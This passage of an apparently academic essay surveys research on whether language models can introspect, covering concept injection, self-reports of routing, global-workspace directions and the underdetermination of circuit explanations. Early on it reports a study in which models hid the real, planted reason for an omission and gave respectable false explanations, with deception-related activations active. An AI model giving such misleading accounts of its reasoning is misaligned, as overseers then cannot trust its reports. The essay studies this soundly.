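Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, did ask for an explanation. They gave three open models requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century" and inserted a sentence into the model's private reasoning as though the model had written it. The sentence came in an extreme version (the model hates humans and so must avoid Einstein) and a milder one (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). The models included the expected item more than 99% of the time without the inserted sentences, but only 7% to 44% of the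 time with them.

When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models rarely gave the extreme version of the inserted reason. DeepSeek-R1 gave it in 5.1% of replies, Qwen3-235B in 17.9% and Qwen3-8B in 1.0%. They gave the milder version more often, in 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2% of replies respectively. These figures seem to include runs in which the model had listed the item anyway and so had no omission to explain. The models often gave respectable reasons instead, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields.

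This looks much like the shopper's explanation of her jacket, and an outsider who read the private reasoning would have found the real cause at once. But the models may have had access to the cause and withheld it. Qwen3-235B gave the milder reason about four times as often as the extreme one, which suggests it was avoiding an ugly statement more than failing to find it. Hao and colleagues also found that activation directions associated with deception and flattery were strongly active during the false explanations. The results are therefore better evidence that models are not candid than that they lack access to the causes of their answers.

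In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make a different objection to tests with hints. An explanation has to leave things out, so one that omits the hint may still describe part of the real process. In their own test, at least 80% of explanations omitted the hint, but some of these passed other tests, such as whether the answer changed when the researchers replaced the written reasoning with three dots.

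Zaman and Srivastava also collected many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For one small model and the hint about a professor, this was close to 90%. For hints hidden in the formatting of the question, extra explanations made little difference. A user normally sees only one explanation, and the chance that it mentions the hint can be much lower. If it is 13%, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentions the hint is still 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. Zaman and Srivastava show that an omission does not make the rest of an explanation false, but a user who needs to know about the hint still does not learn about it from the explanation.

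When a model does mention a hint, that is not evidence of privileged access either, because anyone who reads the hint in the prompt can guess that it had an effect.

### How far the sceptic's evidence reaches

None of these studies shows that models lack privileged access. Each looked for it in a particular task and found either nothing or an effect with another explanation. Most used open models because the researchers needed the models' probabilities or activations. Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence that larger, fine-tuned models may have some privileged access. Singh and colleagues agree that predicting one's own output by simulating it would meet their first condition, though not their second. They also applied a stricter control to Lindsey's experiment with injected thoughts, and again concluded only that success in the original does not establish introspection.

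The comparison with people also makes it less obvious that the strictest standard is the right one. If Carruthers is right, human self-knowledge comes from inference, and a model that interpreted its own behaviour well would be doing what people do. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this weaker sense of introspection and criticise only claims that a model can inspect its own activations.

An inferred report can be accurate, too. A model might read a record of its past choices, conclude that it favours risk, and be right. The sceptic's point is about what such a report adds. Let S be the internal state, X the text that both the model and an outsider can see, and R the report. If the model works out R from X and from general knowledge that the outsider shares, then

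P(S | X, R) = P(S | X)

An outsider who has already drawn every conclusion the text allows learns nothing more about the state from the self-report. Real outsiders haven't drawn every conclusion, so the self-report may still save them hours of work, but they can't treat it as independent confirmation of their own reading of the text.

An inferred report is also more reliable when the rule is ordinary, because the inference is based on what people or other models usually do. It will be wrong about a model that adds by two parallel paths, or one whose training has given it an aim that nobody expected. Developers have the most reason to ask about unusual cases like these.

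## What models notice when their internal states are altered

Researchers can test whether a self-report depends on more than the shared text by changing the model's activations while keeping the text the same. Lindsey's experiment with injected thoughts is the best-known such test, and several groups have since repeated it on open models.

### Concept injection step by step

Suppose the concept is bread. The researcher asks the model to talk about bread and records its activations at one layer just before it replies. After doing the same for many other words, the researcher subtracts their average activations from those for bread. The difference is a list of numbers, v, that represents what is particular to bread.

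In a new conversation, he tells the model that he will inject thoughts into its network on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. On the trials with an injection, he changes the activations h at the chosen layer to

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The change starts just before the question and continues while the model replies. On control trials, the model reads the same words but the researcher adds nothing.

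Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" for no reason could infer from that word that something was wrong. Such an inference would violate his condition that the internal state must influence the report inside the network.

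Lindsey's condition that the model must represent the state as its own is harder to test. If researchers made a model more likely to say "love" and then asked what it was thinking about, it could answer "love" without registering anything about its state. Answering whether a concept has been injected takes an extra step, because an injected concept of bread does not by itself lead to the answer "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence of such a representation and says he did not demonstrate one directly.

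Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reached the success rate of about 20% when the injections were about two-thirds of the way through the network. The commercial Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, which puts the upper bound on their false alarm rate at about 3%. Some versions trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms.

Suppose a model reports 20% of injections and gives false alarms on 3% of control trials. If half the trials have an injection, a positive report raises the probability of an injection from 50% to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.03), or about 87%. A denial is very weak evidence that there was no injection, because it lowers the probability only to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.97), or about 45%.

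The model often failed to detect weak injections, and very strong ones took over its reply. Sometimes it denied an injection in words the injection had plainly influenced. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey tested whether an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. He injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer is no, and the model did not say yes more often. But the model rarely reported an injection unless he told it about the experiment. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection.

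In another of his experiments, the researcher asked the model a more natural question. He wrote "bread" into its reply where the word made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. Both conversations contain the same text, so the answer must depend on the earlier activations. The answer can also be false, as when the model says it intended a word that the researcher wrote.

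Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable, that injection is unlike anything models encounter in training or use, and that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised. He could check only whether a model detected an injected concept and named it correctly. When a model added that a thought felt "overly intense", it may have made that up.

### Detecting an injection and naming it

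In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Excluding incoherent replies, Qwen claimed to detect the injection in 53.9% of trials at the best layer, and Llama in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the upper bounds on their false-alarm rates are about 10% and 6%. The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% and 12.9% of trials.

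Qwen and Llama often made the same wrong guess. "Apple" was the most common wrong name for both, making up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names and 21.3% of Llama's. The models' wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, even when Qwen's "apple" guesses were excluded. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses would probably be related to it, such as "flour" for "bread".

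Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd without having access to what it is. They attribute the correct names to a separate effect of the alteration, which is that adding the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread. A model that has said yes and must now name something will therefore sometimes write "bread" without having recognised it.

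Three more experiments support treating detecting an injection and naming the concept as separate abilities. In one, the researchers put the concept into Qwen's earlier reply, so that it said "Bread." where it would normally have said "Ok." This hint raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4, and it caused no false alarms. In another, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply. Its detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the concept much less often after injections in the later layers. In the third, they recorded how far into its reply Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words in, while correct ones usually came later, after about 43 words in one condition.

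These experiments show that detection and naming can occur separately, but a model may still sometimes name a concept correctly because it recognises it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a smaller Qwen model. With a suitable prompt, the concepts they recovered from the model carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected ones, compared with about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) for perfect recovery of nine equally likely concepts. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection can make a word more likely without the model recognising the word as injected.

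When researchers asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injection, it said yes at many layers as often as it did about itself. They changed their interpretation of this result after an earlier version of the paper, and then focused on layers where Qwen said yes more often about itself. In one such setting, injections still led it to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect injected thoughts in itself more often than it made either of these claims, and only that difference is good evidence of detection.

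### How Gemma detects an injection

Morris and Plunkett warned that an intervention might affect a model's report by a route that bypasses the state being reported. They consider detection the existing test that best withstands this objection. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, they reason that the pattern for bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injection. The paper traces the connection that does exist in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

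The researchers first considered whether some concept patterns simply point in a direction that makes the model say yes. If injecting a pattern v pushed the model towards "yes" by w·v, for some fixed list of weights w, then injecting the opposite pattern would reverse the push, because w·(−v) = −(w·v). In a model that says no by default, an injection and its opposite could then never both produce a yes. The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two patterns, in both directions. For 23.3% of the pairs, Gemma reported an injection both times.

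The mechanism they found has two stages. Features in the later layers, called gates, push the model towards "No" when nothing is unusual. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of other features, called evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to a particular subject, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to general things such as interjections. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, and once the gates are weak enough, the model can answer "Yes".

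To test this, the researchers reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one, and the model then reported an injection in up to 25.1% of cases. Resetting the gates had less effect on the model's ability to name the injected concept. When the researchers began the reply with a claim of detection and let the model supply the name, its accuracy fell from 57.7% to 46.2%.

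Tests of OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish versions from each stage of its training, show when the ability appears. After the initial training on text, and again after fine-tuning on example answers, the model could not distinguish injections from controls and gave many false alarms. False alarms fell almost to zero only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The contrast between the answers seems to matter most, since fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone did not produce the ability. Preference pairs on any of several unrelated subjects were enough to produce it.

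In Gemma, too, the gates were much less developed before this later training. One interpretation is that the training gives a model a strong tendency to answer "No", which a disturbance can then overcome.

The same habit can hide what the network has detected. When the researchers removed a direction linked to refusing requests from Gemma's activations, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested reported 0.3% of injections at first, but 39.9% after reading a document that argued AI introspection is possible. Its false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied an injection, its middle layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers.

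### Unusual prompts and unusual activations

These results don't show what the models detect. In Lindsey's design, "my activations have been altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a model that detects only unusual states would do as well as one that detects alterations. Singh and colleagues separated the two with a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

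Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could only answer that there had been an injection or that nothing had happened. But they also frequently reported an injection when only the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. When a third option was added, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did about as well as chance and favoured the injection answer, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B could not reliably distinguish injection from text manipulation either.

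The result with two answers is not very damaging, because the prompt puts the model in an unusual state and neither answer describes that state correctly. The result with three answers is more damaging, because the manipulation is plainly visible in the prompt and the correct answer is among the options.

Even so, Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection. A system might represent its own states without knowing where they came from. They also could not test Claude, because outsiders can't alter its activations. In one of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could copy a sentence and also name a concept he had injected while they read it, so they did not simply mistake the injection for text.

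The disagreement is partly about what counts as access. Injection and control trials have identical text, so a model that detects only that something is odd still reports a fact about its activations that no reader of the conversation could infer. This refutes the view that models infer every self-report from shared text. It does not show that the model represents the odd state as its own, which introspection in Singh and colleagues' strong sense requires. The mechanism in Gemma fits either interpretation, because its gates respond to a disturbance but the experiments do not show whether anything in the network represents that a disturbance has occurred.

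### Reports on a model's normal operation

Injected concepts are artificial, and a model might be better or worse at reporting states that arise in ordinary use. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report such states. Many recent models divide some of their layers into sub-networks called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few for each token. A typical question was which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". One of the models has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would be right one time in 256. Other questions were about the probabilities of possible next tokens, or what an intermediate layer would have predicted.

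Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are. Geiping distinguishes it from introspection because an observer can check the answers against a state that exists whether or not anyone reports it. Training can change which answers are right, so he took each correct answer from the same run of the network he used for training. He also gave less weight to examples the model could answer by remembering which expert usually handles a given word.

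The models learned most of the tasks but could not learn to report the leading expert's share of the routing weight. Their skill carried over to longer conversations and even to questions about the words of an earlier answer about routing. Where training had changed the routing, they mostly reported the new choice.

A model could still learn to predict the routing from the text. In two of Geiping's tests, the routing changed while the text stayed the same. In one, the change came from tiny rounding differences, which can depend on what else the computer is processing and sometimes change which of two nearly tied experts comes first. The trained model could name one of the two experts but could only guess which had come first. In the other, Geiping forced the router to make different choices, and accuracy remained significantly above chance except when a random expert replaced the top one.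 The reports therefore seem to depend partly on the actual routing, but they do not track its finest details.

### Contents a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal contents that Claude can report without special training. For each token in the vocabulary, they found the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce it, either immediately or later. They calculated how a tiny change in the activation h at one layer affects the final layer's activation, and averaged the result over many positions in a thousand texts:

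J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Averaging picks out patterns the model could talk about in many situations, rather than patterns that lead to a word in one text. The researchers call combinations of a few such directions the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for a table of effects like J.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the direction for "soccer" was prominent. When they swapped this direction for the "rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the activation patterns for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically accounted for only 6–7% of a pattern's variance. Swapping this part put the new answer among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

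They also repeated the test with injected thoughts. When they injected "lightning" only while the model read the question, it later named lightning as the injected thought, without mentioning it earlier in the reply. A constant push to say the word does not easily explain this. But the researchers had chosen the direction because it makes a later mention more likely, and the test measured only whether the model named the thought. The result therefore does not prove that the model recognised the thought as injected.

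Much of Claude's processing does not depend on the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

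A model's report and its behaviour can depend on different representations of the same fact. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked it to name the language, Claude said French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

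A question can also change the internal state that a model reports on. In another task, Claude continued a text with lines of roughly equal width. It broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but numbers were absent from the J-space and swapping them there had no effect. When Claude was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space. It answered 46, and a swap there changed the answer to 65. So even if 46 was accurate, the answer would not show that Claude uses the same representation to decide where to break a line.

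Gurnee and colleagues describe their method as approximate. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a model may be able to report some contents that the method misses. The link between the J-space and reports is also partly built into the definition of the J-space, but that definition did not guarantee that multi-step reasoning would depend on the J-space too.

### From a planted state to a standing rule

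A model that detected every injected concept might still detect none of its own learned rules. Gemma's gates respond to injections because injections disturb the network's normal processing. A rule in the weights is part of that processing, so there is no reason to expect the gates to respond to it. The same applies to a goal learned in training, even one that developers would find alarming.

A model can correctly report an injected concept in a single word, but to report a rule it has to describe how one state leads to another. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in the J-space one after another. A model that reported all three in order would still not have explained how it got from 4 + 17 to 21, which is the kind of step that Haiku misdescribed when it explained 36 + 59.

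Researchers could run a comparable test on reports of a rule by disabling one of Haiku's two paths for addition and seeing whether its explanation of how it adds changed. But to score the explanation, they would first have to inspect Haiku to establish which rule it was following before and after the change.

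## Whether internal evidence singles out one rule

To score Haiku's explanation this way, researchers would have to rely on inspection to establish which rule Haiku follows. They can read every weight and record every activation, so their access to the system is complete. But a rule is a description of what those numbers do, and several descriptions might fit them equally well.

### Quus

Saul Kripke raised a radical version of this doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined an operation, quus, that agrees with addition for small numbers:

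x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

So 68 + 57 is 125, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. All her past answers fit both operations. When she answers 125 to 68 + 57, a sceptic objects that she has always meant quus by "plus", and that by her own rule she should have said 5. Kripke asked what fact about her proves the sceptic wrong.

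Kripke argued that the mechanism producing her answers does not settle which rule she follows, using the example of an adding machine. If a gear slips and the machine prints 5 for 68 + 57, the state of the gears explains the output but not whether it is a mistake. The output is wrong if the designer meant the machine to add, but correct if the designer meant it to compute quus. A machine can also handle only numbers up to a certain size, so its results fit countless operations that give different results for larger numbers.

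Kripke's question is about which answer is correct. Complete access to a network does settle a separate question, which answer it will give. If the weights are fixed and the program always picks the most probable token, running the network on 68 + 57 shows its answer. If that answer is 5, the developers can call it an error because they wanted addition. But they didn't intend any particular procedure, including the two parallel paths Haiku uses to add, so their intentions can't determine whether an odd result is a slip in the procedure or part of it. A description of the learned rule therefore has to include the mistakes the network reliably makes.

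In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg (2025) use an argument like Kripke's to ask what a model will do next. They imagine a language model so reliable that mathematicians start to trust its proofs. Its training examples and past successes are finite, so these always fit some deviant concept as well as the intended one. The model might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it writes 5.

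One could say the same of a human colleague. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows that such deviations are rare and easy to correct, whereas language models already fail in ways nobody expects. They conclude that a model's record could make a theorem almost certain, in the way that a probabilistic test can make it almost certain that a number is prime, but that this falls short of mathematical justification.

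A model that goes wrong on line 1,389 of a proof must contain something that responds to the line's position. Researchers could in principle find it by inspecting the model, without waiting for a proof that long, but current methods can't guarantee this for a large model.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Teachers ask children to show their working because a right answer does not reveal the method. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a blog post from a university course on AI, suggests that inspecting a language model's internals could serve the same purpose, since the model's written reasoning is only more output. It gives the example of a study of small networks in which inspection revealed two different methods.

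Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 problems, so running a network on all of them settles which operation it computes, but not how it computes it. Some of their networks added angles, like the one Nanda and colleagues had analysed. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock. Other networks used a different method, the Pizza.

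Both methods first place the numbers on a circle, as on an ordinary clock face, where 2 is at 60 degrees and 4 is at 120. The Clock adds the angles and gets 180 degrees, the position of 6. The Pizza takes the point halfway between 2 and 4, which lies in the direction of 90 degrees, half of 180. The midpoints for 1 + 5 and 7 + 11, which also make 6 on a clock, lie on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

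Unlike the Clock, the Pizza cannot distinguish the sums of pairs that are opposite each other on the circle. On a circle of 12 numbers, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, where all the lines cross, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate by using several circles on which the numbers are in different orders.

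This weakness shows up in the scores that the two methods give to a possible answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

As before, w depends on the frequency. The extra factor in the second formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the score of the right answer depends on the difference between a and b under the Pizza but not under the Clock.

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one that had constant attention (attention is the part that moves information between positions). When they isolated each of the three main circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. In the standard network, the right answer's score depended much less on the difference between the two numbers. Across new networks with progressively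 stronger attention, the method changed fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and some networks may have mixed the two. Only about a third of the single-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in clear circles.

These results count against inferring a network's algorithm from its correct answers, but inspection did distinguish the two methods. A behavioural tester might have distinguished them too if given the network's scores for all 59 possible answers, not just its top choice.

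### Many circuits for one logic gate

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a more serious problem in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. They then looked for explanations of how it did this, using the usual standards of interpretability research.

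Researchers searched a network for circuits, parts that can compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a simple logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

A made-up neuron shows how the numbers get so large. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if a researcher counts every activation above 0.3 as "on", but an AND gate if she sets the threshold at 0.7. Each choice of threshold limits how she can interpret later neurons, but many combinations remain.

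The team also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithms to the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which involve different intermediate steps. The team took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could correspond to the steps of each. Both algorithms passed every intervention test, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

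As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

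Not all of these explanations are real rivals. The circuit test shows what a part of the network can do alone, which may differ from what it contributes when the whole network runs. Some circuits presumably differ only by a connection that has no effect. The choice between OR and AND for the imaginary neuron also seems forced, because the neuron counts how many inputs are 1, and gates with two values can't express that count. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, since they passed the kind of test that is supposed to show which algorithm a network uses, but XOR has only four ordinary inputs to test them on.

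### Matching any algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements an algorithm by pairing the algorithm's variables with activations in the network. Its definition does not limit how complicated this pairing may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that the test is uninformative without such a limit.

The researchers use a reversible map φ, which turns the activations h at one layer into a new list of numbers, z = φ(h). Some of the numbers in z stand for a variable in the algorithm. The researchers replace these with their values from another input and convert the altered list z′ back into activations, h′ = φ⁻¹(z′). The network then continues from h′. The linear maps they use do little more than rotate the activations. A non-linear φ is a neural network, which they train until the original network's outputs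 after an intervention match those of the algorithm.

According to one theorem, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under certain conditions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must keep enough information to distinguish any two inputs, and for every output, some setting of that layer must produce it. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the layers.

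The match is possible because φ can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated φ can sort the patterns into whatever groups the algorithm requires, and can turn each altered list into activations that lead to the required output.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable φ exists, but the researchers could often find one by training. In one of their test stories, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the last sentence begins "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm works out whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then picks the other one. They matched it to language models from the Pythia family, which have between 31 million and 410 million weights. With a non-linear φ, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size that had random weights, although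 these models could not do the task and the theorem does not cover them. The match was less accurate for the fully trained versions of the smaller models, which had not learned the task either.

In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether x₁ = x₂ has the same truth value as x₃ = x₄. With linear maps, the results of the two comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but non-linear maps recovered them almost perfectly in all three. A conclusion about where a network computes something can therefore depend on the choice of map. One candidate algorithm, which begins by copying x₁, matched the network only about 50% of the time, whichever map was used. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small to fit this algorithm.

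### Readable units in random networks

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar difficulty. Researchers often have a language model describe what a unit responds to, based on passages in which the unit is active. They then score the unit by how well this description predicts its activity in other passages. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights and found that, in many settings, the scores were similar to those for the trained models.

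A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet its units can still get high scores, so a high score can't show that a unit plays a part in a learned rule. The scores are probably high because the text itself is orderly. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, and a unit that responds to one word is easy to describe.

### Restrictions on the map

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones, so that their theorem no longer applies. In the largest Pythia model they tested, the match with a linear map improved during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the match with the most complicated map was nearly perfect from the start. This suggests that the linear match reflected something the model had learned.

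But restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks store information linearly. There is evidence that they sometimes don't, and a linear test may miss a variable that is encoded another way. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear results are more informative, but say they can't justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model gave the right answer, so the maps may have learned part of the task. The researchers recommend deciding case by case whether there is reason to expect a linear encoding.

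Ruling out elaborate maps between algorithms and neurons does not help with XOR. Méloux and colleagues matched each algorithm directly to small groups of neurons and still found too many matches to single out one algorithm.

### New cases and random controls

A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with the stories, where the match was poor when the test stories used names that were not in the training stories. This is a strong reply to their theorem, which does not show that the perfect map could be learned from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs.

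The new cases have to differ from the old ones in a relevant way. The same maps had done well on unseen stories with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test did not reveal their flaws. Kripke's doubt also applies, because an explanation that has passed every test so far can still fail the next one. The reply makes false explanations easier to catch, but it doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will remain.

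New cases are harder to find for XOR. Researchers could set a neuron to a value it never takes and compare the result with each explanation's prediction. If the AND interpretation of the imaginary neuron is right, changing its activation from 0.1 to 0.6 should make no difference. If the OR interpretation is right, the same change should act like a switch from "off" to "on". If the output changed gradually, both interpretations would be wrong. But researchers may learn little about how a network normally works from its response to such values.

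If a method gives the same result for a trained network and a random one, the result is not evidence of anything learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely making this comparison and measuring how abstract a unit is. Interventions can also help show that a unit reflects something learned. Amplifying a unit in Claude made it write about the Golden Gate Bridge, but amplifying a unit in a model with random weights could not do this, however easy the unit was to interpret.

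The random control also shows that the perfect matches Sutter and colleagues found before training are not evidence of a learned rule. It does not help researchers choose between Clock and Pizza, or between the explanations of the XOR network, because those networks had learned their tasks.

### Explanatory virtues

Two explanations can fit the same evidence and still differ in simplicity or scope, qualities that philosophers call explanatory virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want explanations that compress what they explain, that experiments could refute, and that are detailed enough to turn into a working program. A list of all 3,481 sums modulo 59 describes what the networks of Zhong and colleagues do, but it compresses nothing. The Clock formula fits on one line and extends to other moduli.

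Compression counts against the complicated maps if researchers treat the map as part of the explanation. An algorithm with one variable is simple, but it explains little if connecting it to the model takes an eight-layer neural network. Earlier researchers made similar proposals for probes, which, like the maps, can learn a task themselves. According to Sutter and colleagues, those researchers never agreed on how to weigh complexity against accuracy.

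Simplicity helps less with XOR, where Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor a preference for the smallest circuit singled out one explanation. They doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. The simplest account of a trained network also may not be the true one, and scientists face the same difficulty when they choose between proposed laws of nature.

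Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer, not only its outputs. They argue that a given network has a single ideal explanation over a given range of inputs, which they call the ur-explanation, and that other explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it.

This condition rules out accounts that only get the outputs right, such as the schoolbook method for Haiku. But even if a single ideal explanation exists, researchers have to decide which of their candidates is closest to it. To compare a step such as "at least one input is 1" with an activation of 0.5, they have to translate one into the other. They have some freedom in how they do this, and the results on XOR and on flexible maps both arise from that freedom. They could remove it by requiring an explanation to reproduce every activation exactly, but such an explanation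 might be as long as the network itself.

### Explanations at different levels

Some explanations look like rivals only because they describe a system at different levels of detail. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical process that carries out the algorithm. The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms that compute the same thing.

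*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes that Clock and Pizza networks also share a more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, neurons with one frequency are active for a group of possible answers that lie near each other on one circle, and neurons with another frequency are active for a different group. The right answer is the one in all the groups. The researchers found this pattern in Clock and Pizza networks and in simpler networks without attention. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently.

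If they are right, it can be true both that these networks combine several approximate clues and that one of them uses the Pizza algorithm. This largely answers the worry that rival algorithms raise, though the abstract account leaves out details that can matter. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Predicting how a damaged network would fail would therefore require knowing which of the two algorithms it used.

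The appeal to levels does not resolve the XOR case, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. They suggest that researchers might stop requiring a single explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network well enough for their purpose. Physicists already accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic entities but make the same predictions. However, two explanations of a network that make the same predictions for every experiment so far may still make different predictions for an intervention that nobody has tried. Researchers who keep both explanations can look for such an intervention, and until they find one they should rely only on the predictions the two share.

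## How laws of nature can be known when no one observes them

Two physical theories can agree about everything that ever happens and still disagree about which regularities are laws. In Newton's *Principia*, all the planets go round the sun in the same direction, but this is not a law, because a planet going the other way would obey the same laws of motion and gravitation. In *Contact with the Nomic*, Earman and Roberts (2005) imagine a rival theory, Principia+, that puts every planet in the same place as Newton's theory at every moment but adds the shared direction to the laws.

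People who call a regularity a law claim more than that it has no exceptions. They also use it to work out what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. Humean and governing accounts differ on what else the claim involves and on how anyone could have evidence for it.

### Laws as the best summary of events

David Lewis developed the best-known Humean account, called the best-system account. He started from the mosaic, which is the whole history of the universe, past and future, described only by which properties are present at which places and times.

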